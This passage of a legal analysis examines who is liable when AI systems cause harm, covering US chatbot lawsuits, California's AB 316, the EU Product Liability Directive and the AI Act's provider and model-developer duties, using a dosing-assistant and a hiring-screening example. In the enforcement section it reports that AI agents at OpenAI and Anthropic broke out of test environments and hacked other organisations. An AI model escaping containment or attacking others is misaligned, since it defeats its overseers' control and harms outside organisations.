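The prominent American cases of 2026 have not settled whether a developer is liable for another firm's product. Most concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI both develops and offers to the public, so the claimants do not need the component-parts rule to sue it. In February the San Francisco Superior Court, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought together several suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more.

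Microsoft's position is closer to Google's in *Garcia*, because the claimants are suing a company behind the one that runs the chatbot. In one case, Suzanne Adams's estate sued after her son, who had used ChatGPT, killed her. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleges that Microsoft approved the release of a more dangerous version in 2024, knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. If the estate proves this, Microsoft would have taken part in a decision about the product, which is a better basis for liability than supplying computers.

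Courts have mostly dealt with procedure so far. A federal judge refused in April to pause or dismiss *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, a wrongful death suit, in favour of the state proceedings (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

Litigants still dispute whether a chatbot is a product. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google argued in May that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A claimant who loses on this point cannot use the component-parts rule against anyone and must rely on negligence or another claim.

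### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI did so autonomously. The ban covers the model developer, the vendor that adapts the model and the clinic that uses it. Labour unions supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

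AB 316 does not create a duty or make anyone strictly liable, so the patient still has to establish negligence, a defect or some other ground for the claim. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. Defendants keep every other defence, and the statute specifically allows them to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. Members of Congress have proposed federal liability bills, but AB 316 is a state law and changes nothing for a claimant in Florida.

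Developers still have considerable room to defend themselves because they can dispute foreseeability. A developer that is barred from arguing that the model acted on its own when it wrote milligrams for micrograms can still argue that nobody could have predicted the error, using much of the same evidence about how unpredictable the model is. That argument fails if the developer's own tests had already found the model confusing the two units, so the patient needs those test results.

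Each firm can also use evidence of comparative fault to blame the others. The developer can say that the vendor never tested the assistant on kidney patients, and the vendor can blame the labelling firm. This can reduce what the patient collects in a California negligence case, because since 1986 each defendant there has owed only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. The patient can still claim all medical bills and lost earnings from any one of them. If a jury puts 30% of the fault on a labelling firm abroad that the patient cannot sue, the patient loses 30% of the award for pain and suffering.

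## When a model or tool is a defective component under EU law

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. The EU's no-fault Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as a product.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet. Where its articles are unclear, lawyers turn to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, which guide courts but do not bind them.

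### Software as a product

Article 4 lists software as a product, and how the customer gets it makes no difference. The recitals mention programs on a device, in the cloud and sold as a service, so the dosing assistant is a product even if the clinic only opens it in a browser. The general-purpose model behind it is very probably a product too. The recitals refer to AI systems rather than models, but a model that answers requests from a server is software in any ordinary sense.

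A product's *manufacturer* is anyone who develops it, has someone else develop it, or sells it under their own name. A firm that puts its brand on another company's assistant therefore cannot avoid a patient's claim by referring the patient to the company that developed it.

Information is not a product, and the recitals exclude the content of e-books and media files, as well as "the mere source code of software". A defendant could argue that a wrong dose is only information, much as Character Technologies argued about its chatbot's words. That argument seems weak here because the patient's complaint is about a program that calculates doses badly, and under the recitals a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. But it is unclear how far the exclusion extends when the program outputs only text.

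### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what a particular patient or doctor expected. A court considers all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the likely effect of other products connected to it.

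Foreseeable use includes some misuse. The recitals give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration, and a tired doctor who signs a draft without reading it closely seems very similar. Under the recitals, a warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. In the United States, specifically warning the doctor that the tool can confuse units might defeat the patient's failure-to-warn claim. In the EU, the same warning would be one of many circumstances considered in deciding whether the product was defective, and the vendor could still lose.

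Under another recital, a court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every customer of a hosted model may be using the same version, so one successful claim could make the next much easier to prove. However, the recital's example is medical devices, and a defendant would argue that the same model behaves differently in different products.

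### The vendor

The vendor is the easiest contributor to reach, because it is in the EU and made the finished product. Article 8 makes it liable for defects in the assistant, including those caused by a component added within the *manufacturer's control*. A component is within that control if the manufacturer adds it, or authorises or consents to someone else adding it. The vendor chose and connected the model and the interaction tool, so it is liable for defects caused by either, and the patient does not have to work out which one failed.

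Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage, such as the doctor's, does not reduce the vendor's liability as manufacturer, though the patient's own fault can. If several firms are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the whole sum from any of them. If a foreign labelling firm were partly responsible but nobody could sue it, a Californian patient would receive less for pain and suffering, whereas this patient could still recover the full sum from the vendor as long as the vendor could pay. If the vendor is insolvent and no one else is liable, Article 8 allows member states to compensate victims from a special scheme but does not require them to have one.

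A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a connected service or a missing safety update that is still within the manufacturer's control. Suppose the developer updates its model and the new version starts to confuse micrograms with milligrams. The vendor remains liable, even though the assistant worked properly when the clinic bought it, because the vendor agreed to use a model that the developer keeps updating.

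An assistant that finds its own tools is a harder case. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. The vendor could argue that it only made it possible for the assistant to find a database. The patient would reply that the vendor made the connection, because the vendor's own software did. The patient seems to have the better argument, because the drafters were apparently thinking of gadgets that customers choose and connect themselves, and did not address software that makes the choice.

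The Directive normally doesn't cover the clinic, because it uses the assistant and does not make or sell it. The clinic could be treated as a manufacturer if it changed the assistant substantially without the vendor's consent and then put it to use. Otherwise, any claim by the patient against the clinic falls under ordinary national law, which the Directive leaves in place.

### The model developer

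The patient can also sue the developer if the model is a component that the vendor added within its control and a defect in the model made the assistant defective.

The model should qualify as a component, which Article 4 defines as any item, tangible or intangible, that is part of a product or connected to it. The definition also covers a *related service*, a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The developer therefore cannot avoid the definition by arguing that it sold only access to the model, not a copy.

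Whether the model is defective is much less certain. Suppose the developer publishes test results showing that the model misreads units in one medical question out of a hundred, and tells customers to add their own check. The model then performs as documented. The developer would argue that a court must consider a product's instructions and intended users, and that its customers are software firms that can understand the test results. The patient would argue that medical use was foreseeable and that documenting a danger does not remove it.

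The disagreement is about what the public may expect from a component. Article 7 applies the same test to components and finished products, with no lower standard for components sold to professionals. But the safety of a general-purpose model depends heavily on what someone builds around it, and a court could reasonably find that nobody is entitled to expect such a model to calculate doses unaided. The patient's case is stronger if the developer advertises the model to hospitals.

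The patient must then show that the model's defect made the assistant unsafe. It would not have done so if the vendor had included a check that caught every unit error. And if a gap in the interaction database alone caused the injury, the developer is not liable, no matter how often its model confuses units.

A component maker has its own defence under Article 11(1)(f). It avoids liability if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. A developer that sells on standard terms receives few instructions, so it would have to blame the design. For example, it might prove that the vendor's software deleted the units from a prescription before sending it to the model. The defence is weaker if the model made the mistake and the vendor failed to catch it, because both firms then contributed and the Directive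 does not specify how much of the defect must be attributable to the design.

Article 8 has no equivalent of the American rule on substantial participation. If the developer's engineers help design the assistant but the model itself is not defective, the patient would have to argue that the developer helped to "develop" the assistant and is therefore one of its manufacturers.

Fine-tuning also raises the question of who controls the model. If the vendor fine-tunes the model on the developer's own platform, the developer has arguably authorised the change and so kept the modified model within its control. The developer then cannot avoid liability just by showing that the defect appeared after the original release. The developer has a stronger defence if the vendor downloads the model and retrains it on its own computers. If the retraining makes the model more dangerous and changes its purpose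 in a way the developer's risk assessment did not foresee, the vendor becomes the manufacturer of the modified model.

The developer can also raise the *development risk defence*, which requires it to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot rely on ignorance that results from its own failure to test. Member states may exclude the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws and bills, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetically engineered products. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same undiscoverable defect.

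### The tool supplier and the labelling firm

The drug interaction tool fits the definition of a related service well because the assistant could not check for interactions without it. It closely resembles an example in the recitals, the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A related service counts as a component even if it is not a product, which answers the objection the supplier might raise that it provides only information.

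That helps the patient only while the tool is within the vendor's control. The clinic might connect a different database on its own initiative. According to the recitals, the patient can then sue the database's supplier only if the database is itself a product, so the supplier's argument that it sells information rather than a product becomes much more important.

Whether the tool is defective depends on how current the public can expect it to be. A database that lacks a warning from last year is probably defective, while one that lacks a warning issued that morning may not be. An outdated database can be defective even if it was complete when the assistant went on sale, because a defect that develops later in a related service still counts.

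The labelling firm is the hardest to treat as a component manufacturer. Labelled data is certainly an intangible item, and the vendor used it to build the assistant. The patient could also cite the recitals, which allow claims against any manufacturer involved in production whose component is defective. But training changes the numbers inside a model, and the data does not remain there as a separate part. The Directive also excludes information and does not apply to services as such. It defines "data" to deal with the loss of personal files, but does not include data in its definition of a product.

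A court might treat a company that sells a finished dataset of labelled prescriptions as supplying an item, much like a raw material, but treat a company whose workers label the vendor's own records as mostly supplying labour. The subcontractor in the clinic case labelled the vendor's records, so it probably falls outside the Directive. Even if a court called its labels a component, the subcontractor could escape liability by proving that the vendor's labelling instructions were wrong. The vendor remains liable to the patient either way, because the bad labels made its assistant defective.

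### A developer outside the EU

A developer outside the EU is liable in the same way as one inside it. But the Directive has no rules for bringing such a company before a court or collecting a judgment from it, so Article 8 lets the patient sue the importer of the defective product or component, or the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person in the EU with a written mandate to act for the manufacturer. If there is neither, the patient can sue a *fulfilment service provider*, which handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching.

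These rules suit a kettle better than a model. Nobody warehouses or posts a model that runs on a server in another country, so the patient can probably forget about fulfilment providers. An importer is whoever places a product from outside the EU on the EU market, and placing on the market means the *first* supply there. For a model reached over the internet, there are several candidates:

- The developer's EU subsidiary might be the importer if it signs the contracts with European customers.
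- A cloud company that resells the model in the EU might be the importer if it was the first to offer it there. If the developer was already selling to Europeans directly, the reseller looks more like a distributor.
- The vendor might be the importer, since it brings the model to European clinics inside its assistant. That adds little for the patient, who can already sue the vendor as a manufacturer.

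If the developer sells directly from abroad, there may be no separate importer. This is less of a problem with physical goods, because each kettle enters the market once, whereas thousands of customers can use one hosted model without anyone importing a copy. Without an importer, the patient's best hope may be an authorised representative. The recitals mention representatives appointed under EU product safety and market surveillance law, so the patient should check whether the developer has had to appoint one.

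### Finding a contributor nobody has named

Under Article 8(3), a patient who cannot identify any liable manufacturer, importer or representative in the EU can ask a distributor of the defective product to name one, or to name the distributor that supplied it. A distributor that fails to do so within one month becomes liable itself.

This rule would help the patient if a reseller had sold the clinic an assistant that didn't carry its maker's name. But the reseller can satisfy the rule by naming the previous seller, so the patient may have to ask several sellers in turn. The clinic has no such duty unless it also supplies the software to others. Once the patient can identify the EU vendor, the rule doesn't help them find anyone behind that vendor. A distributor never has to list the maker of every component or name the company that labelled the data.

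Denmark may go further. Reed Smith reports a Danish proposal to keep the country's own rules on distributors' fault, under which a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous. It is uncertain whether the Directive permits this, because it generally forbids member states to set stricter or looser rules than its own.

Disclosure is more likely to uncover hidden suppliers. Under Article 9, a claimant who has sued and shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The patient could seek the vendor's supplier contracts, test results and records of which tools the assistant called. According to the recitals, this evidence includes documents that the defendant has to create by compiling what it holds, which might mean a list of everyone who worked on the training data. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary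 and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

Only a defendant owes this duty. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties, and disclosure before a lawsuit, to national law. The patient therefore cannot use Article 9 to demand the model developer's internal tests while suing only the vendor. Once the vendor's contracts name the developer, the patient can sue the developer too and then ask for its records, but needs enough evidence to make that claim plausible as well. A lawsuit can move past the accountability horizon this way, one company at a time, until it reaches a company that has kept no records or a supplier the patient cannot sue.

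Disclosure will probably change practice most in countries where litigants see little of each other's evidence. Reed Smith notes that Belgium's government has acknowledged the new duty goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents. Defendants can also seek disclosure, so the vendor could ask for the patient's medical records to look for another cause of the injury.

### Proving the claim

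The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 makes this easier through presumptions, which the defendant may rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence that it was required to disclose.
- It presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. The recitals include a product that cannot keep the logs the law requires.
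- It presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes.
- If the defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

Writing milligrams for micrograms multiplies a dose by a thousand, an error that may be obvious enough to compare with the bottle. A kidney patient whose dose is 20% too high would probably rely on the presumption for technical complexity instead, because that error is not obvious enough. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such complexity and do not require the claimant to explain how the AI works. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make this presumption easier to obtain, according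 to Reed Smith, though again the Directive may not allow it.

These presumptions help the patient most against the vendor, because a court can presume that the assistant was defective without deciding whether the model, the tool or the labels caused the defect. To win against the developer, the patient must also prove that a defect in the model made the assistant defective, and Article 10 contains no presumption for that connection. A court might read the rule on technical complexity broadly enough to cover it. If not, the patient needs the kind of evidence that Hopkins and colleagues expect will be hard to get from tests of the finished system.

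### Contracts and deadlines

Under Article 15, no contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person. This applies even if the developer's standard terms disclaim all liability, the vendor accepted them or the patient signed a consent form. The companies can still agree, within limits, on who finally bears the loss. A ban on medical use in the developer's terms may also be evidence that a medical product was not a foreseeable use, though that would be hard to believe if the developer knew what the vendor was building.

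The patient has three years to sue, starting when they know, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company to be sued. If the developer's identity is hidden, the three years for suing it do not start until the patient could reasonably have learned who it was.

A separate ten-year limit runs from the date the product reached the market, whatever the patient knew, and extends to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If the assistant goes on sale in January 2027 and injures the patient in 2035, the patient has less than two years to sue, even if the supplier's name is still secret. Article 17 lifts the limit once the patient has sued "an economic operator" that can be held liable. The wording does not settle whether suing the vendor in time also preserves the claim against the developer or whether each defendant has its own deadline.

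A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. A software update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification, but routine updates do not.

### Losses and software outside the Directive

The hiring case fails at the start because the applicant has lost only income. The recitals exclude pure economic loss and discrimination, so even clear proof that the model misread a foreign degree title would not help. The Directive also compensates only natural persons, and it does not cover property they use exclusively for work or data they use even partly for work.

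The patient can claim for earnings lost during months off work after the overdose, because the loss results from an injury. The applicant in the hiring case might also have had a claim if the rejection had caused a medically recognised depression, but it did not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) finds the same gap for AI agents that handle customers' money, since a company that sells one under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries but not for the money the agent loses. The applicant has to rely on other laws. The proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped, but the EU withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the withdrawal with a member of the European Parliament.

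The Directive also excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If the vendor built the assistant on a model that volunteers had published, the patient could sue the vendor, but not the volunteers, for the model's defects.

The law is less clear when a company gives a model away. Supplying a product free of charge can still be a commercial activity, and the recitals treat software as commercial if people pay for it with personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software. A company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid hosting service has an obvious business motive. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small software businesses, cautiously concludes that the business context matters more than a price of zero. Many downloadable models may not qualify as open source, which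 the recitals describe as software that anyone may freely use, change and redistribute and whose source code is openly shared. A model may not meet that description if its developer publishes only the parameters, under a licence that forbids some uses.

### Which products and which countries

The new rules apply to products that a company places on the EU market, or puts into service there, after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but the old directive continued to apply only to products from before that date, so neither directive would have covered a product released on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out the correction, which the EU published in May 2026.

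Older products stay under the 1985 directive, even if they injure someone years from now. Lawyers disputed whether that directive covered software, as Januschewsky notes, and it lacks the new disclosure duty and presumptions. A patient whose clinic uses an assistant sold in 2025 could therefore have a much weaker claim than one whose clinic bought its assistant in 2027.

Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) suggests that a later "substantial modification or update" may bring an older product under the new rules. An update probably does so only if it is substantial, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new from the moment of the change but do not extend this to ordinary updates. Which directive applies is even less clear if a vendor builds an old model into a new assistant. The new directive covers the assistant and therefore the vendor,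 but the developer could argue that its model reached the market in 2025 and that the 1985 directive still governs its own liability.

The Directive takes effect through national laws, and many member states are late. Reed Smith found in late summer 2026 that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had adopted theirs, twelve countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive, although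 it is outside the EU, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

A country's delay in passing its new law matters to the patient because a directive binds member states and does not by itself create duties for private companies. If the clinic and vendor are in a country without a new law, the patient cannot rely directly on the Directive against the vendor. National judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, which might help if the national definition of a product is loose enough to include software, but they cannot rewrite a law that plainly excludes it.

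## When the AI Act treats a company as a provider

The Product Liability Directive does not help the rejected applicant, but the AI Act covers hiring systems. It imposes duties on companies before anyone suffers a loss, and those duties depend on each company's role in supplying or using the system.

The AI Act places the most duties on the *provider*, which is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. This definition resembles the Directive's definition of a manufacturer, and the vendor in the clinic case meets both. But the Directive can make several manufacturers liable for one overdose, whereas a system under the AI Act ordinarily has one provider at a time. In both cases, the vendor is the provider of the system, and the developer is the provider of the model inside it.

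The heaviest duties, such as testing a system and documenting its risks, apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use. The dosing assistant is probably high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must check before sale. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, software that only assists users is no longer a safety component unless a malfunction would endanger health. The vendor could therefore hardly avoid the high-risk rules by saying that its product only assists doctors. The Commission may still reduce the vendor's duties, because by August 2027 it must specify which parts of the Act, possibly including Article 25, can be replaced by equally protective product laws.

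### How a customer becomes the provider

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system that it did not build. The rule is in Article 25(1), and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* prints it alongside the Act's definitions. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency does this if it resells the screening system under its own brand.
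- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer does this if it buys a general office chatbot and has it rank job applications.

The rule on rebranding allows a contract to allocate the duties differently. The agency and the original vendor could agree that the vendor will keep testing the system and maintaining its records. Under the Directive, such an agreement would not affect an injured person's claim.

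A change is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not plan for it in the original *conformity assessment* (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's purpose. Suppose the employer retrains the screening system on records of people it has hired. The vendor remains the provider if it planned for such retraining and assessed it before sale. If it did not, and the retraining makes the system much less accurate for applicants with foreign degrees, the employer probably becomes the provider.

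Article 25(3) covers AI built into other products. If a manufacturer sells an infusion pump under its own name, and the pump includes a high-risk AI dosing system as a safety component, the manufacturer is the provider of that system, even if a software firm wrote it.

### What the first provider still owes

Once a customer takes over as provider of a system, the original company is no longer its provider, but Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate closely with the customer. The 2026 amendments specify that the company must supply documentation good enough to assess compliance, warn of known limitations and ways of failing, and give technical access for testing. They also let authorities fine a company that does not cooperate. If the seller of the chatbot knows that it misreads foreign degree titles, the seller must tell the employer that now uses the chatbot to rank applications. The seller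 can still protect its trade secrets, which may lead to disputes over how much it must hand over.

This duty applies to the first provider of an AI *system*, such as a chatbot. In both cases, the developer sells only access to a model, so it was never the provider of the screening system or the dosing assistant. Its duties to the vendor come from the rules on models and from the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers.

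The first provider is also exempt from the duty if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exemption can help only when a customer changes the system's purpose, because a rebranded or modified system under Article 25(1) was already high-risk.

### Whether a standard clause is enough

Sellers will want to meet this test with a sentence in their terms of use. The wording favours them because it requires clarity but does not mention blocking the use or checking on customers. The legislators could have required technical safeguards here but did not. Elsewhere, the same 2026 regulation bans some AI systems that can produce sexual images of people without their consent, unless the systems have "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures".

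A clause that plainly forbids using the chatbot to screen job applicants is therefore probably enough, even if every customer gets the same clause and few read it. Telling customers to obey the law probably isn't enough, because the law allows high-risk uses if the provider meets the requirements. A clause that permits high-risk uses with the seller's approval probably isn't enough either.

A seller's marketing can make even a well-written ban unclear, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's sales materials. If the terms of use prohibit hiring but the seller's website shows the chatbot ranking CVs, the ban is hardly clear. An authority could even find that the seller intended the chatbot for hiring all along, which would make the seller the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

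Companies already use such exclusions to limit their own duties. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company excluded high-risk uses in its usage policy, restricted them by technical means, and concluded that it was not the provider of a high-risk system. The Swiss company Unique AI, which sells AI agents to banks and insurers, also relies partly on excluding high-risk uses. Both examples show what companies and their advisers consider defensible, but no authority had ruled on either. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Article 25, which could settle how clear a clause has to be.

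If a standard clause is enough, a customer that ignores it becomes the provider and has no right to the seller's help. The employer with the office chatbot would then have to assess a system whose weaknesses only the seller knows. The applicant would bear some of the consequences, even though the employer is at fault for breaking the clause.

### What a model developer owes, and to whom

Articles 53 and 54 impose duties on developers of general-purpose models, whether or not anyone builds a high-risk system on them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the duties and explains which of them do not apply to open models:

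| Duty | Who benefits directly | Are open models exempt? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document how the developer built and tested the model | The AI Office, on request | Yes |
| Explain the model's capabilities and limitations | Vendors that plan to build on it | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Copyright holders | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | The public | No |
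| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Authorities dealing with the developer | Yes |

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these developers. A developer must give vendors documentation, without waiting for a request, that covers the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. If the developer knows that its model misreads foreign degree titles, leaving this out would arguably breach Article 53. The developer owes this duty to the vendor, and the applicant has no right to see the documentation. The list also does not require the developer to name its labelling firms.

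Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties target large-scale dangers, so a developer whose model regularly misjudges career breaks would not necessarily breach them.

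The exemptions for open models never apply to a model with systemic risk. For other models to qualify, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) require the developer to publish the model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use, and to let anyone use, change and redistribute it without paying. A licence limited to research does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to buy a separate licence. But the European Commission (2025) accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses and lets the developer sell optional support. A developer that earns money from optional support may be exempt from documenting its model for vendors and still be liable under the Directive.

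A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative before putting a model on the EU market. The patient in the clinic case might be able to sue this representative under the Directive, but no court has decided whether the Directive's rule covers a representative whose role under the AI Act is to deal with regulators about a model.

The developer can't avoid the Act just by selling its model to a vendor outside the EU that brings a finished system into the EU. According to the Commission's guidelines, the developer is still the model's provider unless it has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the vendor becomes the provider of both the model and the system, and would owe documentation about a model it did not train.

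### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

A vendor that fine-tunes a model could also become the provider of the modified model. The Act does not specify when this happens, but under the Commission's guidelines it happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines' rough test, the vendor is likely to become the provider if the change uses more than a third of the original model's *training compute* (the total FLOP used to train it).

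A common estimate of training compute is six FLOP for each parameter and each *token*, a word or piece of a word, in the training data. Suppose the developer in the hiring case trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The vendor then fine-tunes the whole model once on 100,000 job applications of 500 tokens each, which makes 50 million tokens:

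6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10⁷) = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The threshold is about 67,000 times this amount, so the vendor would need more than 6.6 billion applications of that length to reach it. The vendor remains the provider of the screening system, but only the developer is the provider of the model.

If the vendor neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The compute used by the vendor in the example is still about 1,100 times below this threshold, but the threshold is 60 times lower than the one based on the true compute. A developer that keeps its training compute secret could therefore make a customer more likely to be treated as a model provider.

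Endal and colleagues object that a change requiring little computing power can still greatly alter how a model behaves. For example, fine-tuning on a small set of badly labelled applications could teach the model to penalise career breaks. The guidelines partly allow for this by calling the one-third test indicative, but in its FAQ the European Commission describes it more firmly as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

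A vendor that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the vendor must also meet the duties for such models. The guidelines do not settle who has modified a model when the vendor fine-tunes it on the developer's platform. They treat control of the model's parameters as an important factor, which suggests that the developer may remain responsible.

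The compute test applies only to models. The employer that retrains the finished screening system on its past hires might become the provider of that *system* under Article 25(1), even if the retraining uses very little computing power.

### Who enforces the Act

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office. Those rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market by that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

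The Commission first used its new powers after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Its inquiries became public on 14 October in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. By then it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations in December or January.

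The companies may have a defence because the Act exempts research. Lawyers were already questioning whether the Act covers the incidents when *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) described the inquiries in October. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The requests at least show that the Commission can question a foreign developer without waiting for a victim to sue.

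National authorities supervise most AI *systems*, but the 2026 regulation makes the AI Office solely responsible for some of them:

- The AI Office supervises a system if the same company, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the system and its general-purpose model. This excludes AI in products such as medical devices, and certain systems used in critical infrastructure, policing, border control, finance and the courts.
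- It also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as EU law defines them.

A national authority would therefore supervise both vendors, because each built its system on another company's model. If the model developer had built the screening system itself, the AI Office would supervise that system. A national authority would supervise the dosing assistant even if the model developer had built it, because it is a medical device. The employer also remains under national supervision unless it is the system's provider or belongs to the provider's group.

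Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises:

- Under Article 75a, it can demand information, order a company to preserve data or explain its system, and inspect premises in the EU. It can act after a complaint from a member of the public.
- Under Article 75b, it can end a case by making a company's promises legally binding.
- Under Article 75c, it can order corrections and impose fines. It can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to comply.
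- Article 75d gives companies the right to see much of the file against them, and makes the AI Office publish its decisions with the companies' names.

The power to inspect premises is of limited use against a developer whose engineers and computers are all outside the EU. The AI Office can still demand documents from the developer and order its system off the EU market.

### When the high-risk rules begin

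The European Union has postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products like medical devices. Until the rules apply, an employer that repurposes an office chatbot does not become a high-risk provider, and the chatbot's seller doesn't have to cooperate with the employer.

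Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of its screening system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption also covers an employer that buys a copy in 2030. It ends if the vendor significantly changes the design, but it is unclear whether a new version of the developer's model counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so applicants for government jobs may eventually have more protection than applicants to private companies.

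### What the rejected applicant gets

Suppose a private employer rejects the applicant in 2028, using a screening system that first went on sale that year. The applicant believes the system misread a foreign degree title.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The applicant does not have to know who built the model. The authority can examine the vendor's records and ask the AI Office to obtain the developer's technical documentation, so it can see past the accountability horizon that limits the applicant. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and the applicant cannot force it to investigate or punish anyone.

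The applicant could also approach the national body that enforces equality law. Article 77 allows that body to obtain documents that the Act requires companies to keep, and since the 2026 amendments it does so through the market surveillance authority. Those documents might show that the vendor never tested the system on people with foreign degrees.

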